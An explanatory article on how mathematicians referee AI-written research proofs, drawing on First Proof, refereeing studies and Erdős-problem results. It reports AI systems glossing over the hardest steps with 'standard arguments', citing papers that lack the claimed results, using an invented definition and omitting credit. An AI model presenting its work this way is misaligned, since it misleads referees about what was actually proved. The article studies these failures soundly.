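# How mathematicians referee AI-written proofs of research-level results

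## What a referee of an AI-written proof has to decide

A mathematical proof is an argument that shows a statement follows, without exception, from others that mathematicians already accept. By 2026 AI systems, mostly large language models (programs that learn from vast amounts of text and produce new text), were writing proofs of research-level statements, and specialists had to work out which of these proofs were right. The job resembles refereeing for a journal, where an editor asks a specialist to read a proof and recommend a verdict, and, to some extent, marking an exam. But someone who reads an AI-written proof may have neither a model answer, as an examiner does, nor an author to write to who understands the argument, as a journal referee does.

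### Proofs, lemmas and open problems

The strictest definition of a proof goes back to David Hilbert. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) states it as a sequence of formal statements A₁, …, Aₙ, ending with the statement to be proved, in which each Aᵢ either belongs to a fixed set of axioms or follows from two earlier entries, Aⱼ and Aⱼ ⇒ Aᵢ. Almost no mathematician writes this way. Journals print proofs in prose and formulas, and writers leave out steps that a specialist can fill in. A referee has to judge whether each missing step is routine or a gap, meaning a step that the writer asserts without adequate justification, whether or not it is true. Proofs written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step, come close to Hilbert's definition, but somebody has to translate the prose into Lean first.

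Research-level problems include lemmas, which mathematicians prove on the way to a larger result, and open problems, which are precise statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. A research-level problem arose in a mathematician's own work and is either open or has a proof that its discoverer has not yet published. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) collected ten such questions to test AI systems. Most were lemmas from larger projects, with human proofs of about five pages or less, and many were too small to publish on their own.

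Some tests of research mathematics don't ask for proofs. In FrontierMath, a benchmark by the research organisation Epoch AI, each answer is a number or a symbolic expression, so a computer can mark it. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) describes a similar collection, Benchmarks in Leipzig, with 100 questions from 49 mathematicians, each with a unique answer. Questions that ask for a proof can't be marked by checking a final answer. For example, *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) includes a problem by Richard Schwartz of Brown University that asks for a proof that √3 is the lower limit of a certain set of numbers. The question already gives the number, so a referee has to judge the argument. Checking only the answer would also be inadequate for a yes-or-no question, because a guess is right half the time.

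A broken argument can also reach a right conclusion. Mohammed Abouzaid's question in the first batch was whether one can always smooth out a certain kind of polyhedral surface in four-dimensional space. One can, and the two best AI answers reached that conclusion, but one of them relied on non-overlapping regions around the surface's corners and edges, which cannot exist because every edge ends at a corner. A grader who looked only at the conclusion would have passed it. A grader also can't simply match the text against a known proof because, as Abouzaid and colleagues point out, a question may have several proofs or counterexamples.

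### What the referee can compare against

Grading is easiest when a proof exists but its author has not published it, because the grader then has a reference solution, a proof already known to be correct. For the second batch of First Proof, each contributor supplied a complete proof of at most eight pages, and another specialist checked it for clarity and correctness. *PACE* (2026) does something similar with published results. Its 51 tasks come from 24 papers, and evaluators have the original proofs and scoring notes, which the AI systems do not have. A reference solution gives the grader the right conclusion and shows where the main difficulty is. It helps less when an AI system proves the result in a different way. One system solved a second-batch problem on random differential equations by a method that differed from the human proof and impressed the referees, who had to follow the new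 argument without the human proof as a guide.

When nobody has a proof, the referee relies on solved special cases, earlier failed attempts, and examples that any correct argument must be consistent with. Some problems can also be checked by calculation. The ten number-theory problems in *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) are numerically verifiable, so a computer can expose a false formula, although agreement to many digits does not prove a formula true. Known examples can be more powerful, because they can rule out a whole type of proof. Shmuel Weinberger, who contributed a question to the first batch of First Proof, observed that the AI attempts at it used only two general properties of the spaces involved. An existing paper by Fowler constructs spaces that have both properties, in the form the attempts needed, but for which the attempted conclusion is false. Weinberger could therefore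 reject all the attempts of that type without comparing any of them with his own solution.

It is also hard to find people to check AI-written proofs of open problems. The public database of problems left by Paul Erdős holds dozens of AI-generated proofs. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, thinks many of them are likely to be correct, but for a substantial number, no expert has volunteered to check them, and several of the people who submitted them have said they are not qualified to do so.

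Some claimed proofs are too long for any one reader to take in. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, he released about 17 million lines of Lean code in place of a conventional proof, and the non-profit organisation that develops Lean ran its checker and declared "full confidence" in the result a day later. CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’* puts the length at roughly 250,000 pages. A human can still compare the formal statement at the end of such a file with the conjecture as mathematicians understand it. This comparison is essential because a successful check covers one formal statement under declared axioms and leaves open whether that statement captures the intended problem (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026,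 *From Solvers to Research*).

A short proof can also require more expertise than one referee has. The human solution to the problem on random differential equations took a group four to five weeks, and Jonathan Mattingly, one of its authors, wrote that it needed both people who had the idea for the main argument and people who knew how to prove the estimates behind it. A referee who can check only one of these parts has to leave the other to a colleague.

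### Three kinds of checking

An expert reads a proof in competition grading, journal refereeing and the refereeing of AI output, but starts from different material and produces a different result in each.

| Step | Competition grading | Journal refereeing | Refereeing AI output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the statement | A committee sets a problem it has already solved | The author chooses what to prove | A mathematician, a benchmark organiser or an AI company chooses |
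| Material for comparison | Reference solution and marking scheme | The existing literature | A reference solution in some tests; otherwise the literature, calculations or a formal proof |
| Reading | Graders look for the steps that earn points | The referee tests the argument, then weighs novelty and interest | The referee establishes what the text proves, then looks for false steps, gaps and unsupported citations |
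| Questions to the author | None | The author explains and revises | Often none; the person who submitted the proof may not understand it |
| Result | Usually 0 to 7 points per problem | A recommendation to accept, revise or reject | A verdict on correctness, sometimes with separate verdicts on writing and credit |

At the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, each problem is worth seven points. The marking scheme assigns points to particular steps, so an unfinished solution can still earn some. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) reproduces this procedure with an AI examiner, which is given the problem, the scheme and a correct solution, and told to grade each item independently. Partial credit makes sense for measuring a contestant's skill. In research, an argument worth six points out of seven leaves the statement unproved until somebody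 repairs the argument, so it is more useful to ask how much work the repair would take.

Journal referees answer that question with a recommendation. Unlike competition graders, they also consider whether the result is interesting enough to print. Their approval is strong evidence but not a guarantee, and the papers they receive contain many mistakes. In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich charts counterexamples to claims in 656 papers from before August 2026 on arXiv, a server where mathematicians post work before it is refereed. A central claim needed reworking in 5.95% of the papers, and another 30.49% had an error with a simple repair.

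First Proof borrowed the journal model for its second batch, asking referees to give correctness the most weight and also to comment on novelty, exposition and citations. How interesting the result was mattered less, since a human had already picked the problem. But the proofs were harder to referee in other ways. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that AI systems may cite a published result as if it were stronger than it is, or bury a crucial mistake in a long calculation, and a referee who trusts the citations and skims the calculations would miss these errors.

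### The separate questions in a verdict

"Is the proof right?" runs together several questions that can have different answers:

- Is the argument correct? Each step must follow from what comes before it.
- Is it complete? The text must justify every step that a specialist could not readily supply.
- Does it prove the intended statement, with the same assumptions and the full conclusion?
- Is it new, or does the result or its main idea already exist in the literature?
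- Does it credit the work on which it relies?
- Can a specialist read it and learn from it?

An invented example shows the differences. A mathematician needs a lemma about networks of n points, in which links join some pairs of points. The lemma is that if every point is linked to at least three others, the network contains a closed loop with an even number of links and a length of at most a fixed multiple of log n. An AI system returns a half-page argument. It takes a longest route that never visits a point twice and numbers the points along it 0, 1, 2 and so on. All neighbours of point 0 must lie on this route, since otherwise one could make the route longer. So point 0 has neighbours at position 1 and at two later positions, b and c, with b smaller than c. The links from b and c to point 0 close three loops, of lengths b + 1, c + 1 and c − b + 2. If b + 1 and c + 1 are both odd, then b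 and c are both even, and so is c − b + 2. At least one loop therefore has an even number of links.

The argument is correct and complete for what it shows, but it does not prove the lemma, because it gives no bound on the length of the loop. The result it proves is a textbook exercise, so it is not new. The text is readable but cites no source. If the AI system had added the sentence "The bound on the length follows by a standard argument," the text would claim the intended statement but have a gap at the only hard part of the lemma.

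Real cases divide in the same way. Paul Nelson's question in the first batch required a single function that works for a whole family of objects. Some AI attempts built a different function for each object, which is a much easier problem with a well-known solution. Tamara Kolda judged the best AI answer to her question correct and better than her own because it needed less computation. She then searched for its main idea and found it in an existing paper that the AI had not cited.

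To decide whether there is a proof of what the mathematician asked for, a referee checks that the argument is correct and complete and that it proves the intended statement. The referee also assesses novelty, credit and readability, which determine what the proof is worth to others and who deserves recognition for it. Poor attribution does not make a theorem false, so the organisers of First Proof's second batch told referees not to demand major revisions of a correct, comprehensible solution for poor writing or citations alone. For the third batch they scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, which revealed citation problems that a count of correct proofs would have missed. First Proof (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems correctly, but that only four of its ten solutions had adequate citations.

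Readability is the hardest of the six to define, because smooth prose can hinder the reader. Tao notes that human authors tend to leave signs of difficulty, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, which help a reader see where to slow down. AI-written proofs can make routine and difficult steps look equally easy, so a referee has to find the difficult ones without help from the text.

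### From competition problems to mass releases

These questions became pressing within about two years.

- In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 earned 28 of 42 points on that year's Olympiad problems, after experts had translated the problems into formal languages, as Jiang and colleagues recount.
- In July 2025 an OpenAI model reached gold-medal level with 35 of 42 points, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*.
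- In February 2026 OpenAI published its attempts at the first ten First Proof questions and raised its count of probably correct ones from five to six, while mathematicians were already finding possible holes in at least one of the six.
- In June 2026 First Proof published its second batch, which Nature described as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from training data and formal grading by mathematicians; seven of the ten problems received a passing solution from at least one of four AI systems.
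- That summer OpenAI announced that Astra, then unreleased, had solved ten open problems, and, as Mint's *OpenAI's unreleased Astra AI solves 10 maths problems researchers couldn't crack* reports, its researchers checked the proofs in Lean.
- On 8 September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and by 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge had shown that the accompanying Lean code did not match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.
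- On the night of 5–6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once, of which 719 remained public later that month, fewer than half of them with a main result verified in Lean, as Bañuelos (2026), in *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)*, reports.

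## Why the habits of journal refereeing do not carry over

The specialists who referee AI-written proofs learned the job on papers by other mathematicians, and they seldom checked every line. They read a few places closely and otherwise relied on signs that the author had done the work, such as clear writing, a sensible amount of detail or a name they knew. A language model can produce most of these signs even when its argument is unsound.

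### How referees read a paper

For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2024) interviewed 87 journal editors and eight people who work for publishers, and collected 100 referee reports on correctness. Editors usually ask only one person to check the proofs. The interviewees estimated that this takes eight to ten hours for an average paper, though some had spent 50.

Many referees said they don't read papers line by line. They look for the outline of the argument, then read the key steps in detail. A referee who has worked on the problem often knows in advance where the difficulty lies. One said they would open even a 70-page paper at page 37, "because I know that this is where the action has to be". Referees read other parts less closely. One found the first part of a 34-page paper excellent and "simply believed the second part because it was very plausible".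 Referees slow down when a result looks too strong for the methods behind it, when a lemma conflicts with what they know of the field, or when the level of detail suddenly drops.

Editors know about this and mostly accept it. For *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics* (2010), Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove wrote to 27 editors in March 2009, nine each from journals they considered top, middle and lower level, and 13 replied. Of the 11 who answered the question about how much a referee should check, six wanted every proof checked in detail and five wanted some of them checked. One of the six added that checking some would do in practice. On average, the editors thought that 52.3% of referees check correctness well, with averages of 61.3% at top journals and 42.5% at middle ones. These are the impressions of 13 people, and nobody compared them with the errors that referees missed.

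What mathematicians do with a proof in front of them is easier to see in an experiment. Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, gave eight research-active mathematicians up to eight short arguments in number theory, which was nobody's speciality, and asked them to think aloud. He presented four of the arguments as student work and four as submissions to an expository journal. Between them the eight met 225 assertions that they could have questioned:

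| What the mathematician did | Assertions |
|---|---|
| Accepted it without comment | 122 |
| Accepted it after sketching an informal reason | 33 |
| Accepted it after looking only at examples | 19 |
| Accepted it after working out a small proof | 15 |
| Accepted it for some other reason | 10 |
| Rejected it | 20 |
| Could not decide | 6 |

One assertion was that 3ᵃ + 1 leaves remainder 2 on division by 8 whenever a is even. A participant checked that this held for 3² + 1 = 10 and moved on. The assertion is true, because every even power of 3 is a power of 9 and so leaves remainder 1, but a single case doesn't prove it. Weber suggests that the mathematicians either saw how to turn their examples into a proof or were content with a high degree of confidence. He also notes that nobody spent more than 20 minutes on one argument, whereas a referee may take weeks.

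Readers check a proof even less once it is published. Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011), in *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, interviewed nine tenured mathematicians at a large research university. All nine read published proofs for ideas they could use in their own work. Six said they sometimes read to see whether a proof is correct, and two said they assume it is. In a follow-up survey by Mejia-Ramos and Weber (2014), 118 mathematicians at top American departments largely agreed with the nine. According to Inglis and Alcock (2018), 92% of the respondents said they often start by skimming a proof in a respected journal for its main ideas.

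Researchers dispute whether mathematicians really skim a proof first. In *Skimming*, Inglis and Alcock defend their earlier experiment, in which they recorded mathematicians' eye movements during proof validation and found no sign of a first skim. Weber and Mejia-Ramos contest that analysis, and critics have pointed out that the proofs were very short. The interviews are therefore good evidence of what mathematicians consider acceptable, but weaker evidence of how they read.

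### Gaps that a referee lets pass

In *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs* (2020), Andersen used interviews about refereeing to examine the gaps that mathematicians deliberately leave in published proofs. Andersen observed that referees limit how many gaps of certain kinds get into print. But according to Greiffenhagen, the seven mathematicians Andersen interviewed typically compared a result with what they already knew and examined it in detail only if it surprised them.

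The philosopher Don Fallis, whom Geist and colleagues cite, distinguishes enthymematic gaps, where the author has checked the missing steps but omits them for brevity or style, from untraversed gaps, where the author has never tried to verify them. The two can look identical on the page, so a referee who accepts "it is easy to see that" is guessing that the author has checked the steps.

Mathematicians' verdicts on one of Weber's student arguments, a proof that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n, depended on that guess. The argument went from n · n = 3x straight to the conclusion that 3 divides n, omitting the theorem that a prime which divides a product must divide one of the factors. All eight mathematicians saw that this theorem would fill the gap, but five called the proof invalid, two called it valid and one would not decide, because they couldn't tell whether the student was entitled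 to use the theorem. The undecided mathematician said that the proof would be fine if Weber had written it.

It is hard to guess which missing steps a language model could fill in. With a student or a colleague, the student's course or the colleague's publications give the referee some idea. A model's training text may have included the relevant theorem many times, but that doesn't show that the model had worked out a valid argument, or any argument, when it produced "it follows that".

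### Why referees trust authors

Six of Weber's eight participants said that they check a colleague's proof differently from a student's. Four explained that they tend to assume a strange step is wrong if a student wrote it, but will try to make sense of it if a mathematician did. Similarly, an editor who replied to Geist and colleagues listed situations in which "almost nothing needs be checked", including when the author is well known and has their own interest in submitting a correct paper.

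Referees give more trust to authors whose earlier papers have held up. This is sometimes favouritism, but Greiffenhagen's interviewees gave reasons for it. Referees have little time, and a mathematician with a good record is less likely to be wrong than a stranger. Referees limit this trust to the areas where the author has a record, and read more carefully when an expert moves into a new one. They also keep track of authors who are known for sloppy papers. An author who publishes a serious mistake can lose standing, and so has a reason to check before submitting. All the interviewees put the main responsibility for correctness on the author. One assigned 100% of it to the author and 85% to the referee, admitting that the numbers add up to more than 100%.

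Checking also continues after the referee has finished. Serious mistakes usually come to light when somebody tries to use the result or prove it another way, and the author often finds them. Until that has happened, many mathematicians are cautious. *The role of testimony in mathematics* (2020) observes that many want several experts to vouch for a proof before they build on it without reading it. It attributes this to experts checking in different ways, depending on what they know and prefer, so each additional one may catch what the others missed. Experts also differ in their verdicts. *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013) found substantial disagreement among 109 mathematicians over a single calculus argument.

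A light reading by one referee is a reasonable compromise when a competent author has already checked the paper and has something to lose if it is wrong, and when readers will depend on the result. With an AI-written proof, the first two conditions may not hold at all, and the third may not hold if nobody needs the proof.

### What the cues are worth when a model wrote the text

A person who can explain a hard argument clearly has usually understood it. A language model can write a false step as smoothly as a true one, so good prose is little evidence of good reasoning. It is also hard to tell from bad writing whether a proof is wrong. Melissa Lee of Monash University, in an article republished by ACS (2026), describes a colleague who tried to read one of the papers in OpenAI's October release. He told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, it would have gone "straight into the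 bin". Rejecting a badly written paper is fair when its author can rewrite it, but the rejection doesn't settle whether the theorem is true.

A model can also produce detail quickly. A human author who writes out three pages of estimates has spent hours on them, probably because the estimates gave trouble or because readers would doubt them, so the referee can take the length of a passage as a rough guide to its difficulty. But a model can generate three pages about a step that any specialist would grant, and those pages may be entirely correct without helping the referee check the step that matters.

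Correct jargon used to suggest that a writer had read a field's papers and talked to its specialists, but models pick up the vocabulary from text. In First Proof's second batch, Abouzaid and colleagues report, several solutions to Richard Schwartz's problem reused the terms "T-patterns" and "bends" from an earlier paper of his, and even its labels B, T, D and H, without citing it. Three of the four systems solved the problem by adapting his earlier proof to the new setting. The familiar terms showed where the argument came from, but the referees still had to check whether the adaptation worked.

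An author's name is also weaker evidence when the author is a model. Models have track records worth using, but these are much harder to apply to the next proof than a person's record. A mathematician builds a reputation in a narrow area over years, whereas a model answers questions in every field and its makers replace it within months. Its results also vary a great deal from one problem to the next. On the ten problems of the second batch, systems that produced nearly publishable proofs of some statements made no substantial progress on Larry Guth's question in metric geometry. If a well-known mathematician submits an AI-written proof, their name is good evidence only to the extent that they have checked the argument. Some journals have begun hiding authors' names from referees anyway. In 2022 the American Mathematical Society introduced double-blind refereeing at two of its journals to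 reduce bias.

The most serious loss may be that of an author who can answer questions. When Nick Katz refereed Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he emailed Wiles questions, and Wiles could answer most of them easily. One that he couldn't answer exposed a fundamental flaw, which Wiles later repaired. Katz had missed the flaw when he heard Wiles lecture on the proof. His question was useful because Wiles knew the argument better than anyone else and could recognise that he had no answer.

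A referee can also question a chatbot, and the reply may contain the missing step. But the reply is also AI-written mathematics, so the referee has to check it too. A prompt, confident answer from Wiles would be mildly reassuring, but a model tends to give one whether or not its argument is correct. The referees in First Proof's second batch could not question the systems at all, because the rules required each system to solve the problems in one go, with no further interaction. The referees could consult one another, but only to clarify mathematical questions.

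### Careful in the easy places

Abouzaid and colleagues had 39 solutions to grade in that batch, and at least two specialists read each one. A recurring theme in the reports was that the AI systems handled routine parts of an argument in meticulous detail and glossed over the hardest steps. Some solutions asserted that a key claim followed from "standard arguments", or cited papers that do not contain the claimed result. This summary of the reports gives no count and covers systems that were public in late May 2026, so newer models may not show the same pattern. It is still the most important finding for people used to refereeing for journals, because it undermines the reason for sampling.

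Sampling works if the parts that a referee checks are informative about the parts that the referee skips. With human authors they usually are. Somebody who is careless with the main step is often careless elsewhere too, so a clean set of routine steps is mildly good news about the rest. The size of this effect follows from Bayes' rule:

odds that the key step is right, after the check = odds before × P(routine steps are clean | key step right) / P(routine steps are clean | key step wrong)

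An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose a referee starts with even odds on the key step, then checks ten routine steps and finds no fault. If human authors write ten clean routine steps 90% of the time when their key step is right and 45% of the time when it is wrong, the clean steps double the odds that the key step is right, and the referee's confidence rises from 50% to 67%. But if a model's routine steps are clean 99% of the time whether or not its key step is sound, the referee's confidence stays at 50%, and checking another hundred routine steps would not raise it.

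The referee who "simply believed the second part" of a paper after an excellent first part was reasoning this way. The inference is risky but has some basis when the author is human, whereas it can be worthless for an AI-written proof, especially if the first part contains the definitions and standard reductions and the second contains the new idea.

Going straight to page 37 is a better habit, because the referee chooses the place by its difficulty. But it depends on the proof following a route the referee knows. For three of the ten problems in the second batch, AI systems produced arguments that differed from the human solution, and a new argument may be hardest somewhere else. A sudden drop in detail is still a useful warning, and may be more useful than before if models tend to be brief where a proof is hardest. However, a citation or a confidently worded sentence of normal length can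 hide a missing step without any visible drop in detail.

### The errors in published papers

Human papers are full of mistakes too. Greiffenhagen cites a 1935 list of 500 published errors by 330 mathematicians. Mathematics has survived such mistakes, so one could object that AI-written proofs don't need a different kind of refereeing.

*Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes a recent informal test that supports the same conclusion. Castillo-Ramirez used AI to check a few dozen published papers in research areas that interest him. It flagged a mistake in five of them, and he confirmed all five himself. One was in his own 2023 paper in *Semigroup Forum*, where ChatGPT 5.6 Sol reported that the proof of Theorem 17 misdescribed certain maps but that the theorem still seemed to hold. His co-author had pointed out the same problem a few months earlier.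 Some of the other mistakes were worse, because the theorems as stated had counterexamples.

Five correct flags out of five is weak evidence that the AI's flags are usually right. If only 55% of such flags were correct, five in a row would still be correct about one time in twenty. Castillo-Ramirez also chose the papers by interest rather than at random, and he had long doubted the calculation in his own. If "a few dozen" means between 24 and 48, he found mistakes in roughly 10% to 21% of the papers, but that rate can't be generalized to mathematics as a whole. Even for these papers it is a minimum, because he says he doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed. The test does show that an AI system can find errors that referees missed, and that a specific objection is quick to check. Castillo-Ramirez can verify a claim that a lemma fails for n = 2 in a few minutes, whereas certifying every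 proof in a paper could take weeks.

The old habits let errors through even when the cues were informative, so their record is no reason to trust them with AI-written proofs. Mathematicians can also tolerate many of the errors in human papers, because a human author usually has a working idea and slips in carrying it out, and the theorem often survives. In the figures that Tim Gehrunger charted, papers with an error that was simple to repair outnumbered those whose central claim needed reworking by about five to one. If a model has glossed over the hardest step, there may be no working idea to repair.

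The other difference is responsibility. The guidelines of the American and European mathematical societies make the author responsible for correctness, and an editor Greiffenhagen interviewed said this is because the author knows the paper better than anybody else, "by several orders of magnitude". Someone who submits an AI-written proof can take responsibility for it and still know it less well than the referee does. Some of Greiffenhagen's interviewees had seen a mild version of this in younger mathematicians who wanted a journal to accept a result before they relied on it themselves, and considered this an unacceptable use of referees.

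Two mathematicians have proposed changes to how journals handle submissions. David Craven argued in September 2026 that authors should check a paper with a language model before submitting it. Castillo-Ramirez would have journals offer an AI check at submission. The referee would start with any specific objections the check raised, which are more useful than an impression of the author. If it raised none, the referee would still have to read the proof. Castillo-Ramirez also wants each paper to have a public record of reported mistakes and whether anyone has confirmed or fixed them, because journals rarely publish corrections.

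## Fixing the claim: the intended statement and whether it was already known

A referee can spend a week confirming every line of an AI-written proof and then learn that it answers a question nobody asked, or that somebody published the answer in 1961. Four checks before reading the proof reduce this risk:

1. Write down the exact statement that the text claims to prove, with every assumption, the definition of each technical term and, for a yes-or-no question, the answer it gives.
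2. Compare that statement with the source of the problem, including any other place where the same author posed it.
3. Look for a loophole or misprint. Try extreme cases that the wording allows, and see whether one of them settles the question cheaply.
4. Search for an earlier solution.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

The simplest failure is to argue for the wrong answer. Abouzaid and colleagues report that in First Proof's second batch, referees rejected two submissions, 1D and 8D, that tried to prove something false. Problem 1, by Ted Slaman and Dariusz Kalociński, asks roughly whether there is a structure in which every symmetry can be defined using some finite list of elements, but no single list works for all the symmetries. Slaman and Kalociński had built one from the rational numbers under addition. Submission 1D argued that no such structure exists, and most of its text was spent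 verifying an extra assumption that it didn't need.

Problem 8, by Sam Payne and Jidong Wang, asks whether a certain way of reversing the order of one collection of objects extends to a larger collection that contains it. The answer is yes, but 8D argued that it is no. Payne and Wang had estimated a 60–70% chance that a sufficiently advanced AI system would both see that the answer should be yes and construct the extension. Both failed submissions came from Momus, a harness from Princeton. Its developers reported that a timeout or similar fault had corrupted at least four of its calls, so the two failures are weak evidence about the underlying model.

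The referees had reference solutions, so they could see the mistake at once. With an open problem, a referee can still note which answer the proof gives and test it on small cases. Mathematicians also sometimes start by trying to prove the wrong answer. Sucharit Sarkar and his co-authors spent two to three hours trying to prove a property that had to hold for the answer to Problem 7 to be yes, then looked for a counterexample and found one immediately. All four AI systems correctly answered no to that problem.

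Other submissions answered a different question from the one posed. Submission 4B proved a weaker theorem than the one Larry Guth had posed, and the weaker theorem follows from standard facts. Submission 10D had to show that a certain algebra is "properly proximal", but it used an invented and plainly wrong definition of the term, so its strategy had nothing to do with the problem. A referee who starts by writing out the claim and its definitions can catch both faults before reading the argument.

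### Solving the printed words

It is harder to notice when a proof answers the question exactly as printed but the person who posed it meant something else. Problem 654 on the Erdős problems website, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom runs, starts with n points in the plane, no four of them on a circle. Must one of the points have almost n different distances to the others, meaning a share of n that approaches 100% as n grows? Erdős asked this in 1997 and admitted that it was perhaps too optimistic. In earlier papers he had asked a weaker question with one more condition. The two sets of assumptions are:

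- As printed: no four points lie on a circle.
- With the earlier condition: no four points lie on a circle, and no three lie on a line.

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that Aletheia, an AI agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini models, found a counterexample to the printed version. For a large whole number m, k runs through the m consecutive whole numbers starting at 10. The points lie on the vertical axis at heights 3ᵏ and −3ᵏ and on the horizontal axis at positions 2ᵏ and −2ᵏ, so each axis has 2m points and n = 4m.

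No four of these points lie on a circle. A circle crosses each axis at most twice, so two of the four would have to be on each axis. Write the circle as x² + y² + ax + by + c = 0. Setting x = 0 shows that the two heights multiply to c, and setting y = 0 shows that the two horizontal positions also multiply to c. Ignoring signs, a power of 3 would then equal a power of 2, which is impossible for positive exponents.

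Each point also has too few different distances to the others. Any point on the vertical axis is equally far from 2ᵏ and −2ᵏ on the horizontal axis, so the 2m points there give only m different distances. The other 2m − 1 points on its own axis add at most 2m − 1 more, so the total is at most 3m − 1, which is less than three quarters of n. The same count works for a point on the horizontal axis, so the answer to the printed question is no. Aletheia's proof also contains a long lemma showing that distances along an axis never equal distances between the axes. The argument doesn't need it, because equal distances would only lower the total.

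The construction fails if the problem also limits how many points can lie on a line, because half of its points lie on a single line. Aletheia had identified this extra condition and attempted that version too, but its answer was wrong. Feng and colleagues therefore claim to have solved only part of Problem 654, even though the counterexample fully settled the problem as the website stated it at the time.

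A referee can find the second reading of Problem 654 by comparing the website with Erdős's earlier papers, but could have checked the source of Problem 75 and still missed the loophole. Problem 75 concerns graphs, networks of points and links. A set of points is independent if no link joins any two of them, and the chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed to give linked points different colours. A stronger version asks for a graph whose chromatic number is ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity, and in which any n points include an independent set containing at least a fixed fraction of them.

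Another of the team's AI models built such a graph out of pairs (x, y), with x before y in a huge ordered set, and linked each (x, y) to each (y, z). Any n pairs include at least n/4 with no links between them. If a coin toss puts each element that occurs in the n pairs into group A or group B, each pair has a one-in-four chance of having its first element in A and its second in B. Some outcome therefore gives at least n/4 such pairs, and no two of them are linked, because the element they shared would have to be in both groups. The proof that the graph needs ℵ₁ colours contained an invalid step, which the team repaired by assuming the continuum hypothesis, a statement about infinite sizes that the usual axioms neither prove nor refute.

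The loophole is that the graph has more than ℵ₁ points, whereas Erdős wanted exactly ℵ₁. Bloom's website had accurately copied the question from a 1995 paper in which Erdős left out this condition. He had included it in a 1982 paper and in another paper from 1995. The team learned this from outside experts after checking the proof. The 1982 paper also turned out to contain essentially the same argument.

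A surprisingly easy proof of an old problem is a good reason to reread the statement. The flaw in Problem 124 was easier to notice because its solution followed trivially from known results. But an easy proof can also answer the intended question. Feng and colleagues describe Aletheia's solution to one part of Problem 935 as being at the level of a graduate student exercise, and they found no fault in the problem's wording.

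### Seven hundred open problems

The same study gives the best available figures for how often an AI system answers a problem's literal wording rather than the intended question. Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on 700 problems that Bloom's website listed as open. An AI verifier that read the answers in ordinary mathematical prose kept 212. Human mathematicians cut these to 27, and closer study left 13.

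The team counted an answer as technically correct if its argument was sound under some reading of the printed statement, and as correct as intended if it also settled the question Erdős meant to ask. They reached a definite verdict on 200 of the 212 answers and found the other 12 ambiguous.

| Verdict | Answers | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not as intended | 50 | 25% |
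| Correct as intended | 13 | 6.5% |

Of the 63 technically correct answers, 50 missed the intended question, so a referee who checked only the logic would have accepted almost five times as many answers as deserved it. Flawed answers were more common, but a referee can catch those by reading the proof carefully. The referee has to look beyond the proof to notice that the problem's author left out a condition.

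These shares describe answers that had passed the AI verifier. They don't show how many of the 488 answers it discarded were correct, and Jiang and colleagues warn against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs. The graders were experts who worked with the team that built the system and consulted outside specialists on some problems. Their grading was less independent than First Proof's refereeing, but outsiders can check the verdicts using the published remarks on each problem.

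Even the 13 answers that were correct as intended were not all new:

| What the team found | Problems |
|---|---|
| A new solution to the whole problem | 652, 1051 |
| A new answer to one of several questions in the problem | 654, 1040 |
| A correct solution for which people later found an earlier source | 397, 659, 935, 1089 |
| A solution that Aletheia had located in the literature | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 |

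Feng and colleagues count five new solutions and eight earlier ones in their abstract, but their section headings imply four and nine. Problem 659 probably explains the difference. A 2014 blog post by Adam Sheffer contains essentially the same result, but its argument omits one configuration that a full solution has to rule out. On either count, most of the 13 problems already had solutions, and Feng and colleagues conclude that these problems had stayed "open" because they were obscure rather than hard.

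### Searching for an earlier solution

Three months before that study, OpenAI had publicly confused an open entry on the website with an unsolved problem. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke posted in October 2025 about ten Erdős problems "listed as open" on the website, and about partial progress by GPT-5 on eleven others. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

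Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a paper with a solution (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). GPT-5 had found such papers. The post disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had repeated the claim apologised. The Decoder blamed the ambiguity of "found solutions", which can mean devising a proof or locating one.

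Bloom also said that the literature search was impressive enough without the exaggeration. Finding a lost solution saves other mathematicians from working on a problem already solved, and gives credit to the person who solved it. It also gives a referee a published proof to compare with any new one. Such finds are now common. Using data up to 30 June 2026, a community wiki cited by Jiang and colleagues lists 77 Erdős problems under literature search.

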